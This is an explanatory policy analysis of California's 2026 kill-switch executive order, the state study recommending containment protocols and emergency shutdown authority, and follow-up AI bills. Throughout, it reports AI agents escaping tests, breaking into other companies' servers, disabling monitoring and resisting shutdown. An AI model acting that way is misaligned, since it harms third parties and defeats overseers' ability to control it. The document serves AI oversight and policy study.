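Newsom's office implies that his position did not change. In the recitals, Newsom presents a steady series of steps: an executive order on AI in 2023, the expert group in 2024, SB 53 in 2025, an order on the government's use of AI in March 2026 and the verification laws in September. The record gives this account some support. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California announced a wider study of catastrophic risks. The March order came before the hacks became public, and the Governor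 of California (2026) was already presenting it as a response to Trump's rollback of protections. Newsom's interest in AI regulation, and his habit of contrasting himself with Trump on it, therefore did not start with the hacks.

The continuity was mostly in Newsom's process of asking experts for advice and then signing fairly modest rules. None of the earlier steps led toward a kill switch in particular. Neither the 2025 expert report nor SB 53 called for one, and the March order mainly concerned how the state buys and uses AI. Someone who had followed only the steps Newsom lists would have expected more transparency rules in September 2026 rather than a kill switch.

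Most likely several of these explanations are true. The hacks gave Newsom a respectable reason to reopen a question he had closed, Coxon and Amodei made it politically risky for him to stay quiet, and OpenAI's new position made it less risky to act. A politician who cared only about safety could have signed the same order that week as one who cared only about the presidency, and both would have talked about safety, so Newsom's public statements don't reveal his motive.

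His choices are slightly better evidence of his motives than his words. Asking for a study committed him to very little, which fits the view that he mainly wanted to be seen acting. But he kept pushing for legislation after his agencies recommended something stronger than he had asked for, when he could have ignored their report. Outside groups want him to go further. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, asks him to call lawmakers back before he leaves office in January so they can pass the recommendations and immediately limit the use of AI to automate AI research.

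By the start of December, Newsom had not called a special session, although he had said in September that the stakes were too high to wait. He told the press club that he wanted to do something that would "actually" produce a result. That is a sensible reason not to summon lawmakers who haven't agreed on a bill, but not calling a session also spares him a vote he might lose in his last weeks as governor.

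## What the September 2026 order says about a kill switch

Order N-9-26 deals with the kill switch in a single 26-word clause. Newsom asked about requiring a kill switch for frontier models and having an outside body continually check that it works. He did not define the switch or say what it should stop, who could use it, or what penalty a company without one would face. The outside checking is the most specific part of the clause and the main thing it adds to SB 1047.

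That checking would depend on two laws Newsom signed nine days before the order. He used the order's first two paragraphs to speed up their implementation.

### Earlier deadlines for two new laws

Paragraph 1 of the order is about SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's law providing for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the state-approved bodies that would do the checking. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law gave GovOps until 1 January 2028 to decide how organizations apply and what qualifies them. Newsom moved the deadline up eight months, to 1 May 2027.

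Paragraph 2 is about AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. Newsom moved GovOps' deadline for opening the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that early drafts set the deadline at 1 January 2027 before legislators delayed it by two years. Newsom reversed a little over half of that delay.

Newsom could speed this up without the Legislature because he was only telling his own agency to work faster. AB 1405 also bans anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits without registering, but the order leaves the start of that ban at 1 January 2029. Registration will therefore be voluntary for about 13 months.

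SB 813 sets no deadline for GovOps to approve the first IVO, and Newsom did not add one. Even if GovOps publishes its criteria on time, organizations must then apply and GovOps must evaluate them. A legislator who wants an IVO to check a kill switch can hardly count on one being approved before mid-2027.

In the order, Newsom described the IVO law as "first-in-the-nation". According to the law firm WilmerHale's blog post *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

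### How an independent verification organization would work

An IVO is an AI auditor that GovOps has approved as an expert in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing how to measure them. Under SB 813, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A company, university or nonprofit applies to GovOps, describing its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
2. GovOps judges the application against its published criteria. In writing them, it has to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies that the IVO would assess.
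3. An AI developer hires the IVO. It can pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.
4. The IVO assesses the developer's model and reports back to the developer.
5. Once a year, the IVO sends GovOps and the Legislature a report on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding.
6. GovOps can suspend or end its approval if the IVO, for example, misrepresents something in an audit report or has a lapse in cybersecurity.

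No developer currently has to hire an IVO, and SB 813 expressly rules out any such duty. The main incentive to hire one is legal. If someone later sues over harm that a model caused, the court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The yearly reports describe the IVO itself and don't have to include its findings about any model. SB 813 also gives IVOs no right to enter a laboratory or see a company's data, so they would depend on the access the developer agreed to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a July hearing, describes a stronger proposal that Anthropic made in June. Under that proposal, outside evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish their own review, including any disagreement with the company's main conclusions.

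The Legislature weakened SB 813 over the summer. In the version the committee analyzed, a seven-member commission would have published common standards for auditors, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have been qualified to judge whether a model exceeded the minimum. The enacted law has no commission and lets each IVO propose its own methods. Two IVOs could therefore test the same kill switch quite differently, and a developer would have a reason to hire the less demanding one. GovOps can limit this through its criteria, which it has not yet written.

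AB 1405 adds rules for auditors. They can't evaluate their own work, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must also give the company a written report that lists any deficiencies and anything they could not examine. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lifts the restriction as soon as the audit is over. Auditors who hope to work for a company they audit, such as OpenAI, may therefore be reluctant to criticize it.

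These rules apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. No California law requires a kill switch, so the rules would not normally apply to a check of one. They probably would if the Legislature made the switch mandatory. An IVO that had helped a developer design its switch could not then verify it.

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The Business Software Alliance argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by directing GovOps to follow existing professional standards where practicable and to accept audits companies have already had done for similar purposes. The objection would be stronger if IVOs became compulsory, which Newsom asked GovOps to consider.

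### The four changes GovOps had to study

Paragraph 3 gave GovOps 59 days to send Newsom recommendations on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to state law, "including at least" four that he listed. GovOps was therefore free to conclude that a kill switch was impractical. It could also add its own ideas, so it stayed within its instructions in November when it recommended giving the state power to order shutdowns. Nobody could have sued if GovOps had missed the deadline, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

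The first change on the list would require all large frontier developers to have IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations. Inspectors there could see how a company runs its tests, which is when the break-ins of 2026 happened. The danger is that inspectors who work beside a company's engineers, at the company's expense, may come to share the company's views. It is unclear whether Newsom meant a permanent team or one that visits every few months.

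The second change would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce under SB 53. The verifiers would use standards that an IVO had found adequate. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so private organizations would decide how good a framework must be, a decision the Legislature has avoided making. Newsom did not specify whether verifiers should check that a company follows its framework or that the framework is good enough.

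The kill switch is the third change on the list. The fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and Newsom specified that these should include the ones large developers had recently reported. GovOps would therefore need a definition that covers the Hugging Face hack, which Cal OES had found too minor to report under SB 53. About 700 AI agents took part in that attack, according to *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026) in the Daily Bruin, UCLA's student newspaper.

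The definition would also have to cover the Anthropic cases, in which a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet, so it couldn't depend on whether a model was trying to escape. But a definition written around past break-ins may miss other dangers, such as an agent that quietly copies its model's weights to another machine inside the company and attacks nobody.

Newsom limited the on-site IVOs to large frontier developers, but the kill-switch clause refers to "frontier models" without mentioning company size. If he was using the terms as SB 53 defines them, a small company that trained a frontier model would need a kill switch but not an on-site IVO. The Legislature would probably put these duties in the Business and Professions Code chapter created by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), where those definitions already apply.

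### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

A developer could not tell from the clause what to build. A kill switch might close public access to a model, stop every server running it, or halt the training of an unfinished model. For an agent, it might cut off internet access but leave the underlying model working for everyone else. A switch that only closed public access would not have stopped the 2026 break-ins, because they happened in the companies' own tests.

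Newsom also didn't limit the switch to copies of a model that the developer controls. Without that limit, a company that publishes its model's weights could not comply. He probably didn't mean to ban open-weight frontier models. Legislators spent much of the summer of 2024 working out the limit for SB 1047, and anyone drafting a law from Newsom's clause would have to settle that dispute again.

Newsom did not say whether the developer, the IVO, a state official or a judge could use the switch. Under the clause, the IVO would check that the switch works but would have no power to use it. An inspector who noticed an agent attacking another company might only be able to tell the developer.

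The clause also sets no conditions for a shutdown, so a company could wait for confirmed damage or act on a suspicion. It doesn't specify how quickly the company would have to act or who could decide to turn the model back on, and it mentions no penalty. If legislators added a kill switch to SB 53, they would also have to amend that law's penalty clause, which imposes fines only for specific failures.

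The requirement to check "on an ongoing basis" also needs more detail, since it could mean constant monitoring or a test every quarter. The requirement is sensible because a yearly audit might miss a problem for months. For example, a developer might have a procedure that stops its model in three data centers, then rent space in a fourth and forget to update the procedure. A full test on the live service would interrupt customers, while a test on a separate copy might not reveal the forgotten data center.

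None of this is a serious fault in a request for advice, since answering such questions was GovOps's job, but it did make the order easy to misreport. The Fox Business headline on Cirrone's article referred to a kill switch "mandate", although the article's summary called the switch "proposed". Coffey (2026), in *Governor Newsom signs executive order for AI 'kill switch'*, reported for a San Diego television station that the order asked AI researchers to develop a switch, but it asked a state agency whether the law should require one. The Daily Bruin wrote that an outside organization "will continually monitor" the switch, which will happen only if the Legislature passes a law requiring it.

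The San Diego public broadcaster KPBS was more careful in its summary of Kay's (2026) report, *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, warning that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. Newsom had told GovOps to find out whether one was feasible, among other things.

### How the clause compares with SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required ways of disabling a model, one of which Tech Monitor called a "kill switch" in its report on the 2024 veto. Newsom used the same nickname in his order but did not bring back the bill's definition of a full shutdown.

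| Subject | SB 1047, final text | Kill-switch clause of Order N-9-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A duty on developers, if Newsom had signed it | A question for GovOps; any duty would need a new law |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned models | "Frontier models", which under SB 53 have no cost test |
| What has to stop | Training, the model and its derivatives, where the developer controls them | Not stated |
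| When the capability has to exist | Before initial training begins | Not stated |
| Who decides to use it | The developer, or a court in a lawsuit | Not stated |
| Outside checking | A yearly audit of compliance with the whole bill | Continual checks of the switch by an IVO |
| Computing clusters | Operators must be able to shut down a customer's resources | Not mentioned |
| Critical infrastructure | The developer must consider the risk of disruption | Not mentioned |

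Newsom revived the basic idea that the developer of a very powerful model should be required to have a way to turn it off. Kuang correctly reported that some of the topics on which Newsom sought recommendations came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed. But for the kill switch, Newsom kept the bill's aim and left out almost all of the legal mechanisms for achieving it.

The continual outside checks are new, and they address a weakness in SB 1047. The bill did not explicitly require developers to rehearse a shutdown, so an annual auditor might have done little more than read the written procedure. An IVO would have to verify that the switch worked and keep checking it. The improvement in independence is smaller, since developers could pay their own checkers under either system, although the state would now decide who qualifies.

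The most important omission from Newsom's list may be SB 1047's rule for computing clusters, which would have given the companies that own the machines a way to cut off a dangerous model if its developer couldn't or wouldn't. The list also doesn't mention considering how a shutdown would affect hospitals or power companies, and a law would need to.

SB 1047 applied from the start of training, so it covered models that a company had not yet released. A new law would have to do the same to be of much use against incidents like those of 2026. IVOs might not be well suited to checking unreleased models, because the approval criteria in SB 813 concern an organization's ability to assess a model "in operation", which does not obviously include checking whether a developer can stop a training run.

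### The four advisers and the first reactions

Newsom had told GovOps to consult national experts, and on 23 September the Governor of California named four:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI
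- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford University professor who studies the governance of new technology and advised the US AI Safety Institute

The group had less than eight weeks to advise GovOps, which was responsible for the recommendations. Its members knew a lot about government and regulation, but most of them did not run large AI systems, which was a slight mismatch with an order that asked first about technical feasibility. The governor's office said they would also consult technical AI safety researchers.

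Only Goldman mentioned shutdown when the appointments were announced. He listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. Hadfield called independent oversight urgent, Nelson praised verification, auditing and transparency, and Reich wanted to speed up the science of testing AI. All four welcomed the order, but their comments suggest that most of them were more interested in overseeing and testing AI than in a kill switch.

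Outside the group, the Daily Bruin found cautious support among UCLA lecturers. Sanford Williams, who teaches law, called a kill switch a promising step that might limit the damage from new technology, but said regulating something so widespread was "without a doubt" a job for the federal government. Ajwang Rading, who teaches public policy, said regulation could help keep powerful models under human oversight and that there was still time to introduce safety measures.

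Valerie Sizemore, a leader of the protest group Stop AI, was much less impressed. She thought the kill switch targeted a vague future takeover rather than specific threats. That criticism is a little unfair, because the order responded to actual break-ins and called for a broader definition of reportable incidents. She wanted California to seek a court injunction against developing new models without independent safeguards. She cited Florida, whose attorney general had asked for a temporary injunction in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 28 September.

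Sizemore also told the Daily Bruin that people rely on AI too heavily to notice when it becomes dangerous, so nobody would see a need for the switch even when there was one. The 2026 record gives her some support, since at least one of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. An IVO could confirm every week that a switch worked and still not help if nobody realized it was time to use it. The on-site inspectors elsewhere on Newsom's list might do more to solve that problem than the switch, if their job included watching what the models were doing.

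## What the study recommended in November 2026

GovOps advised against relying on a single kill switch. It recommended that developers prepare a risk containment protocol, meaning a tested plan for stepping in at several levels, from one misbehaving agent to the computers that run the whole model. It also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown if a company could not or would not contain a dangerous model, a power Newsom had not listed in his order.

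The agency made these proposals in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. According to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026), the study is 85 pages long and also covers safety standards, outside auditors, incident reports and the use of AI to build better AI.

### Why one switch is not enough

Shutting down a popular frontier model takes a procedure with many steps, not the single on-off control that "kill switch" suggests. The model may be answering customers, running thousands of agents and helping the developer's own engineers all at once, on servers in several data centers, some of them rented.

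A single switch could also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent doing a programming job for one customer starts probing a stranger's network. If the company can only shut everything down at once, it must either tolerate the intrusion or cut off every other customer, possibly including hospitals. Many managers would wait for more evidence. A company that can stop just the one agent has much less reason to wait.

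Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, had expected this part of the report to be "kind of silly / not useful", but he was pleasantly surprised and thought GovOps had made some very useful points about how an emergency power should work. Newsom's office quoted him in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of favorable reactions.

### The levels of a risk containment protocol

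The levels GovOps had in mind include agents, access, deployment and computing power. The exact steps would depend on the company, but they might look like this:

- At the level of agents, the developer ends one agent's task, cancels its passwords and cuts its internet connection. Other agents keep working.
- At the level of access, it suspends a customer's account, or turns off a risky feature, such as the ability to run programs, for all customers.
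- At the level of deployment, it withdraws the model from its products and perhaps puts an older one in its place. Its own staff may still be able to use the withdrawn model.
- At the level of computing power, it stops the machines. This also ends training and internal use, along with anything harmless that was running there.

The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, and the developers would have needed to act on the agents or the machines. A protocol written mainly with customers in mind could therefore look thorough but not cover the kind of incident that led to the report.

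With several levels to choose from, a company could also choose too mild a response. It might cut off one agent and overlook 50 others working on the same task. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so this is plausible. A good protocol would need rules for moving from a narrow step to a broader one, and would need to name someone who can make that decision at any hour.

Developers would have to write the plan and demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to the CalMatters article that Lost Coast Outpost republished. An IVO would test the protocol, and a senior company official would certify it. The testing is probably the biggest practical improvement on SB 1047.

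The certificate would make a particular person answerable for the claim that the protocol works. An executive who has to sign it is likely to ask the engineers hard questions first. But the signature would matter much less without a penalty for signing a false certificate, so legislators would need to include one.

The testing depends on IVOs being willing to fail paying clients. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". GovOps recommended that the state license IVOs and revoke the licenses of any that lose their independence or expertise. SB 813 already lets GovOps withdraw its approval for some kinds of misconduct, so this would be a fairly modest change.

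GovOps also recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to IVOs, so that companies no longer choose their own. This would address the pressure Saurous described much more directly, because an IVO that failed a company's protocol would not be risking its next contract. But the recommendation is weak, since GovOps only asked the state to consider the change. Bullock noted that GovOps had left the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the IVOs. He took that as encouraging, though it also means that the companies will have a chance to lobby on the point that matters most to them.

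### How the state could order a shutdown

The emergency shutdown authority would work roughly as follows:

1. A model poses an imminent threat of catastrophe or major loss of control.
2. The company has the chance to contain the model itself, presumably by following its protocol.
3. If the company cannot or will not do so, a state official orders it to shut the model down.
4. The order takes effect immediately, so the company can't keep the model running while it argues.
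5. A court reviews the order afterwards.

In its press release, the Governor of California's office described an "authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency" without mentioning that the company would have to fail to act first. Lost Coast Outpost was clearer, reporting that the power would apply when companies refused to contain systems that had gone wrong. This condition makes the proposal much less drastic, because a company that stopped its own model promptly would never receive an order.

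It also raises the question of how long the company would have. A company may be working hard on a problem and still be failing, and at some point an official would have to decide that it can't succeed. A deadline in the law would make that decision easier, but one reasonable for a slow data leak could be far too long for an attack on a power grid. "Will not" is also difficult, because it would cover a company that honestly believes its model is safe as well as one protecting its revenue.

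The trigger also needs more detail. Legislators could borrow the figures in SB 53 to define the scale of a catastrophe, but they would have less guidance for deciding which losses of control are major. A reasonable test might be how many machines an agent has reached, or whether the developer can still find and stop every copy.

GovOps did not name the official who would decide. The governor is the obvious candidate and answers to voters, but a governor considering a run for president might be too eager to use the power or too afraid of the consequences. Cal OES receives the incident reports and has experience with emergencies, but mostly with ones such as fires and earthquakes. The Attorney General might find it awkward to issue an order and then defend it in court as the state's lawyer. The official chosen would need technical staff who could tell within hours whether a company's reassurances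 were true.

SB 1047 left control of the shutdown to the developer, and the state would have had to persuade a judge to overrule the developer's decision. GovOps's proposal would instead have the official shut down the model first, and the company would then have to go to court to get it turned back on.

The main argument for this is that it is faster. A judge can issue a temporary order quickly, but the Attorney General would first have to gather evidence about a system that only the developer fully understands. The disadvantage is that if the official is wrong, the company and its customers lose the service until a court rules, and a later victory won't give them back the lost days. A short deadline for the court's review would limit the damage, as would a rule that the order lapses unless a judge confirms it.

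Newsom's order left open who could use a switch. GovOps has partly answered that question, but a state shutdown order might conflict with federal law, and it can't stop copies of a model that the company doesn't control.

### Faster reports, wider coverage and a cap on automated research

GovOps recommended cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that companies must report. An emergency power is little use if the state learns about the emergency two weeks later. Even 48 hours could be too slow if an agent is still attacking people, and the deadline doesn't help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed. Mandatory evaluators inside the companies might notice those sooner. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, listed such evaluators among the report's proposals in a statement that the governor's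 office reprinted.

GovOps also proposed applying SB 53's heaviest duties to more companies. Those duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing can avoid them. Under the proposal, a company that spent enough on AI research and development would also count as a large frontier developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, supported this change. The change would close a gap in the law, since a laboratory without customers can still train a dangerous model and run it internally.

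Lost Coast Outpost listed several other recommendations. The state would set its own safety and security standards, taking account of national and international ones. SB 53 lets each company write its own standards. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, reversing one of the cuts legislators made to SB 53 in 2025. A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

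The most far-reaching of the linked proposals concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. At its extreme, this could become recursive self-improvement, which the California governor's press release described as a model designing its own successor without human input. The fear is that each generation would build the next faster than people could check it.

GovOps recommended giving the state a standby power to cap automated research once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to such research. AI Special Session, which is campaigning for an emergency session of the Legislature, quotes the agency as writing, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

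Officials could use the shutdown authority to stop a model that is already causing trouble, while the cap would slow work that might produce a more dangerous one, even when no existing model is causing trouble. An official could probably recognize an agent attacking a bank more easily than the point at which research has become too automated, so the disclosures about computing power would matter a lot.

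### One break-in under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing power to train. On 1 March 2027 an agent running on the model gets out of the test environment, breaks into a delivery company's servers and copies its customer records. The test ends that evening and the agent stops. Nobody is injured, and the cleanup costs $3 million. The developer discovers the break-in at noon on 10 March.

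| Question | SB 1047, if it had become law | SB 53, now in force | GovOps's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer have ready? | A means of full shutdown, and a protocol describing when it would use it | A published framework that covers its response to critical safety incidents | A risk containment protocol that an IVO has tested and a senior official has certified |
| Must it stop the model? | Yes, if its own protocol calls for that | Yes, if its own framework promises that | It must be able to contain the model at the appropriate level |
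| When must it tell the state? | By noon on 13 March, if the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | Probably never | By noon on 12 March, if the wider definition covers the break-in |
| How could the state stop the model? | The Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction | SB 53 gives it no way to do so | An official could order an immediate shutdown, but only if the emergency conditions were met |

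Under SB 1047, the developer would have had a decent argument for not reporting the incident. The agent acted without a user's request, which was one of the bill's categories of incident, but the company could say that stealing delivery records did not make a mass-casualty attack more likely. The Attorney General could answer that an agent able to break out and attack a stranger unprompted had shown the skills that would make a worse attack possible.

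The Attorney General would also have faced the bill's exception for "reasonable evaluation", in the wording of the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A test that was supposed to be sealed but had a path to the internet may not have been reasonable, in which case the ban would still have applied.

A fine was possible because the incident involved theft and property damage. For a first violation, it could have been up to 10 percent of the training cost, or $20 million here. The break-in itself would not have been a violation, so the Attorney General would have needed to show that the developer had breached one of its duties, for example by taking too little care or ignoring its own protocol, and that the breach had caused the harm.

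SB 53 gives the state far fewer options. Nobody was hurt, so the developer would probably have nothing to report unless the agent had deceived the developer, in which case it would have until 25 March to report it. The delivery company could also file a report through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which is open to the public. If the developer had ignored its own framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. He could also sue under other laws, as Rob Bonta did over the Hugging Face hack.

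GovOps's proposals would change reporting the most. Cal OES would probably hear about the break-in by 12 March, because Newsom had asked for a definition that covered incidents like those of 2026. The developer would have a tested way to cut off the agent, although the agent had stopped nine days before anyone knew about it. The state could ask what went wrong and might be able to demand repairs, since Woodside also listed a power to require "corrective action" among the recommendations.

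The state could not order a shutdown in this case, because nothing is imminent once the agent has stopped and the company hasn't refused to do anything. The same would have been true of the Anthropic break-ins by the time the company found them, so the new power would have made no difference there.

The power would matter if a few facts were different. Suppose that on 10 March the agents are still running, have reached 40 companies and are getting into an electricity supplier's systems. The developer thinks the intrusions are harmless and wants to let the test finish. An official could reasonably find that the threat is imminent and that the company will not act, and order it to stop the model that afternoon. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would first have had to ask a judge for an order, and under SB 53 he would have had to find another law to use.

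### Support, criticism and the companies' response

Most of the recorded praise comes from a page that Newsom's office published the day after the report. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI wrote there that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law. People who work on the details gave more useful comments. Bullock thought the incident-reporting proposals were close to what he would have recommended, but warned that a lot would depend on the legal wording.

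Several supporters had already been working for something similar. AVERI exists to promote outside auditing, so it was unlikely to oppose a report that would make it compulsory. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of them. These supporters have relevant expertise, but their approval is weak evidence that a skeptic would find the plan workable. Freedman himself expected disagreements over logistics, timing, costs and the division of power between the states and the federal government.

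The most politically forceful criticism came from people who wanted the state to go further. AI Special Session supports the recommendations but wants legislators to cap automated AI research now. It argues that the technology moves faster than government, so it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. The Anthropic break-ins support this argument, because a company missed something happening on its own computers for months, and the state would presumably be slower.

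GovOps's more cautious approach also has merit. Nobody has much experience measuring automated research, and a cap based on a bad measure might restrict harmless work or be easy to evade. Collecting the figures first would help. But the speed of a standby power depends on how quickly the people holding it act, and the agency's plan would need someone to watch those figures constantly. AVERI agreed with GovOps that monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement should be the first priority for IVOs, which suggests that both understood the problem.

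Bullock's first reaction shows how easy the proposal is to misread. He joked that he had not expected to find the state "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six, but the campaigners complained that the state had not banned it.

Another objection concerns the shutdown authority itself. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, argued that authorizing a shutdown in law is easy, but someone still has to know what evidence justifies it, who can act and whether the procedure works. It made the same criticism of proposals in Congress. The GovOps recommendations address the last point well, since an IVO would test the protocol in advance. They only partly address the evidence and don't address who decides. Those gaps are forgivable in a set of recommendations, but in a law they would leave officials improvising during an emergency.

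A shutdown order would affect the companies' businesses. Lost Coast Outpost quoted Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and a former leader of Newsom's expert group, as saying the company was encouraged that the report moved the discussion forward on matters such as independent evaluation.

Supporting independent evaluation does not imply supporting a state shutdown power. In 2024 Anthropic objected to letting the Attorney General seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. GovOps's proposal goes further, because it would let an official act before any harm had occurred and before a judge had heard the case. Anthropic's view may have changed since 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his November essay that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". By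 including "or required", he accepts that a law might compel developers to do this, but the passage doesn't specify who should decide that something looks wrong.

OpenAI was already building automated shutdown capabilities, so it may find the containment protocol fairly easy to accept. An order from a state official would be harder for any company to plan for. In the Governor of California's press release, GovOps secretary Nick Maduros rejected the idea that safety and innovation conflict, calling them "two sides of the same coin", which is more a slogan than a reply. A better answer to a worried company is that the proposed power would apply only after the company had failed to contain its own model.

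### Bills and the special session in December 2026

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has made the firmest commitment to a shutdown law. In a statement that the governor's office reprinted, he said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and added, "That begins to change in January." He promised shutdown authority along with standards, independent verification and full incident reporting. He did not say who should hold the shutdown power or when they could use it. He also left himself room to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

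The new Legislature met on 7 December, and its members introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would place state evaluators inside large laboratories, and another would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also reported on the plan to put independent auditors inside the companies, an idea Newsom's September order had asked GovOps to study.

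A package of bills that lawmakers described as "landmark" would create safety standards, strengthen human oversight, ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A shutdown plan is the company's part of what GovOps proposed. To give Becerra the "real shutdown authority" he has promised, legislators would also have to let the state order a company to use its plan.

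The bill that attracted the most attention deals with automated research. Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act at a joint press conference on 7 December (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Cal OES would adjust the caps every three months, and the companies would have to produce monthly safety reports for independent verification. CBS News called the limits "speed limits" in the headline of *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

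Some legislators already want to go further on automated research than GovOps, which favored a standby power and no immediate cap. The bill would have Cal OES decide every quarter how much automated research is safe. The agency would need much the same expertise as the official who orders a shutdown, so legislators could sensibly build up one technical staff for both.

According to Wolffe, Newsom would have preferred a special session, in which the laws could take effect immediately. With a new Legislature arriving, Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to call one, if he decided he needed it. The executive order Newsom planned for the week of 7 December could save agencies some months if the bills passed, but it would not require any company to prepare for a shutdown.

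Without a special session, the bills will follow the ordinary calendar, which starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. According to AGORA, SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect almost a year after its introduction. On a similar timetable, a shutdown bill would reach Becerra in the autumn of 2027 and bind companies from January 2028. Companies would have most of a year to ask for changes like those that weakened SB 53 in 2025.

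## What a shutdown could stop and who could lawfully order it

A shutdown law would work well on models that a company runs itself but badly on copies that other people hold. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two hosted models from all users worldwide on the day it received a federal order. It is less certain that California could lawfully issue such an order, because no court has ruled on this kind of state power.

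### From a training run to a stranger's copy

A training run is the easiest thing to stop. The developer halts the jobs on its machines, and no customer loses anything because the model isn't on sale yet. But developers normally save copies of the weights during training, which lets them resume the run later. Someone therefore has to make sure that nobody restarts it and that no saved copy is running elsewhere in the company. California could enforce an order against a developer based in the state even if the machines were in Texas, since it would be fining or suing the company. It could not enforce one against a foreign laboratory with no business in California.

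Stopping a finished model on the developer's own servers is nearly as complete, provided the developer knows where every copy is running and its staff still control the machines. That control isn't guaranteed. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that swarms of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent with those privileges might be able to interfere with the developer's shutdown software, and some AI models have resisted being turned off in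 tests. The switch therefore needs to be somewhere the agent can't log in to, and someone has to be able to cut the power as a last resort.

Many businesses get a developer's model through a cloud company, which may run it on its own machines. The developer can withdraw permission, but the cloud company's staff may have to stop the servers. That might take one phone call if the two companies have agreed on a procedure, and much longer if they haven't. A law that put the shutdown duty only on developers would leave the cloud company's part to their contracts. California could put a similar duty on cloud companies, as SB 1047 would have done for large clusters, but it would have little power over a foreign partner running a copy in its own country.

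An agent already active on other people's machines is harder to deal with, because stopping the model doesn't undo what the agent has done. If the model still runs on the developer's servers, stopping it stops the agent, but any program the agent installed keeps running, and any password it stole and passed on still works. For example, switching off the Claude model that published a malicious software package would not have removed the package from other people's systems. A state order could require the developer to tell the owners what to look for, but the owners would have to clean up their own machines, many of them outside California.

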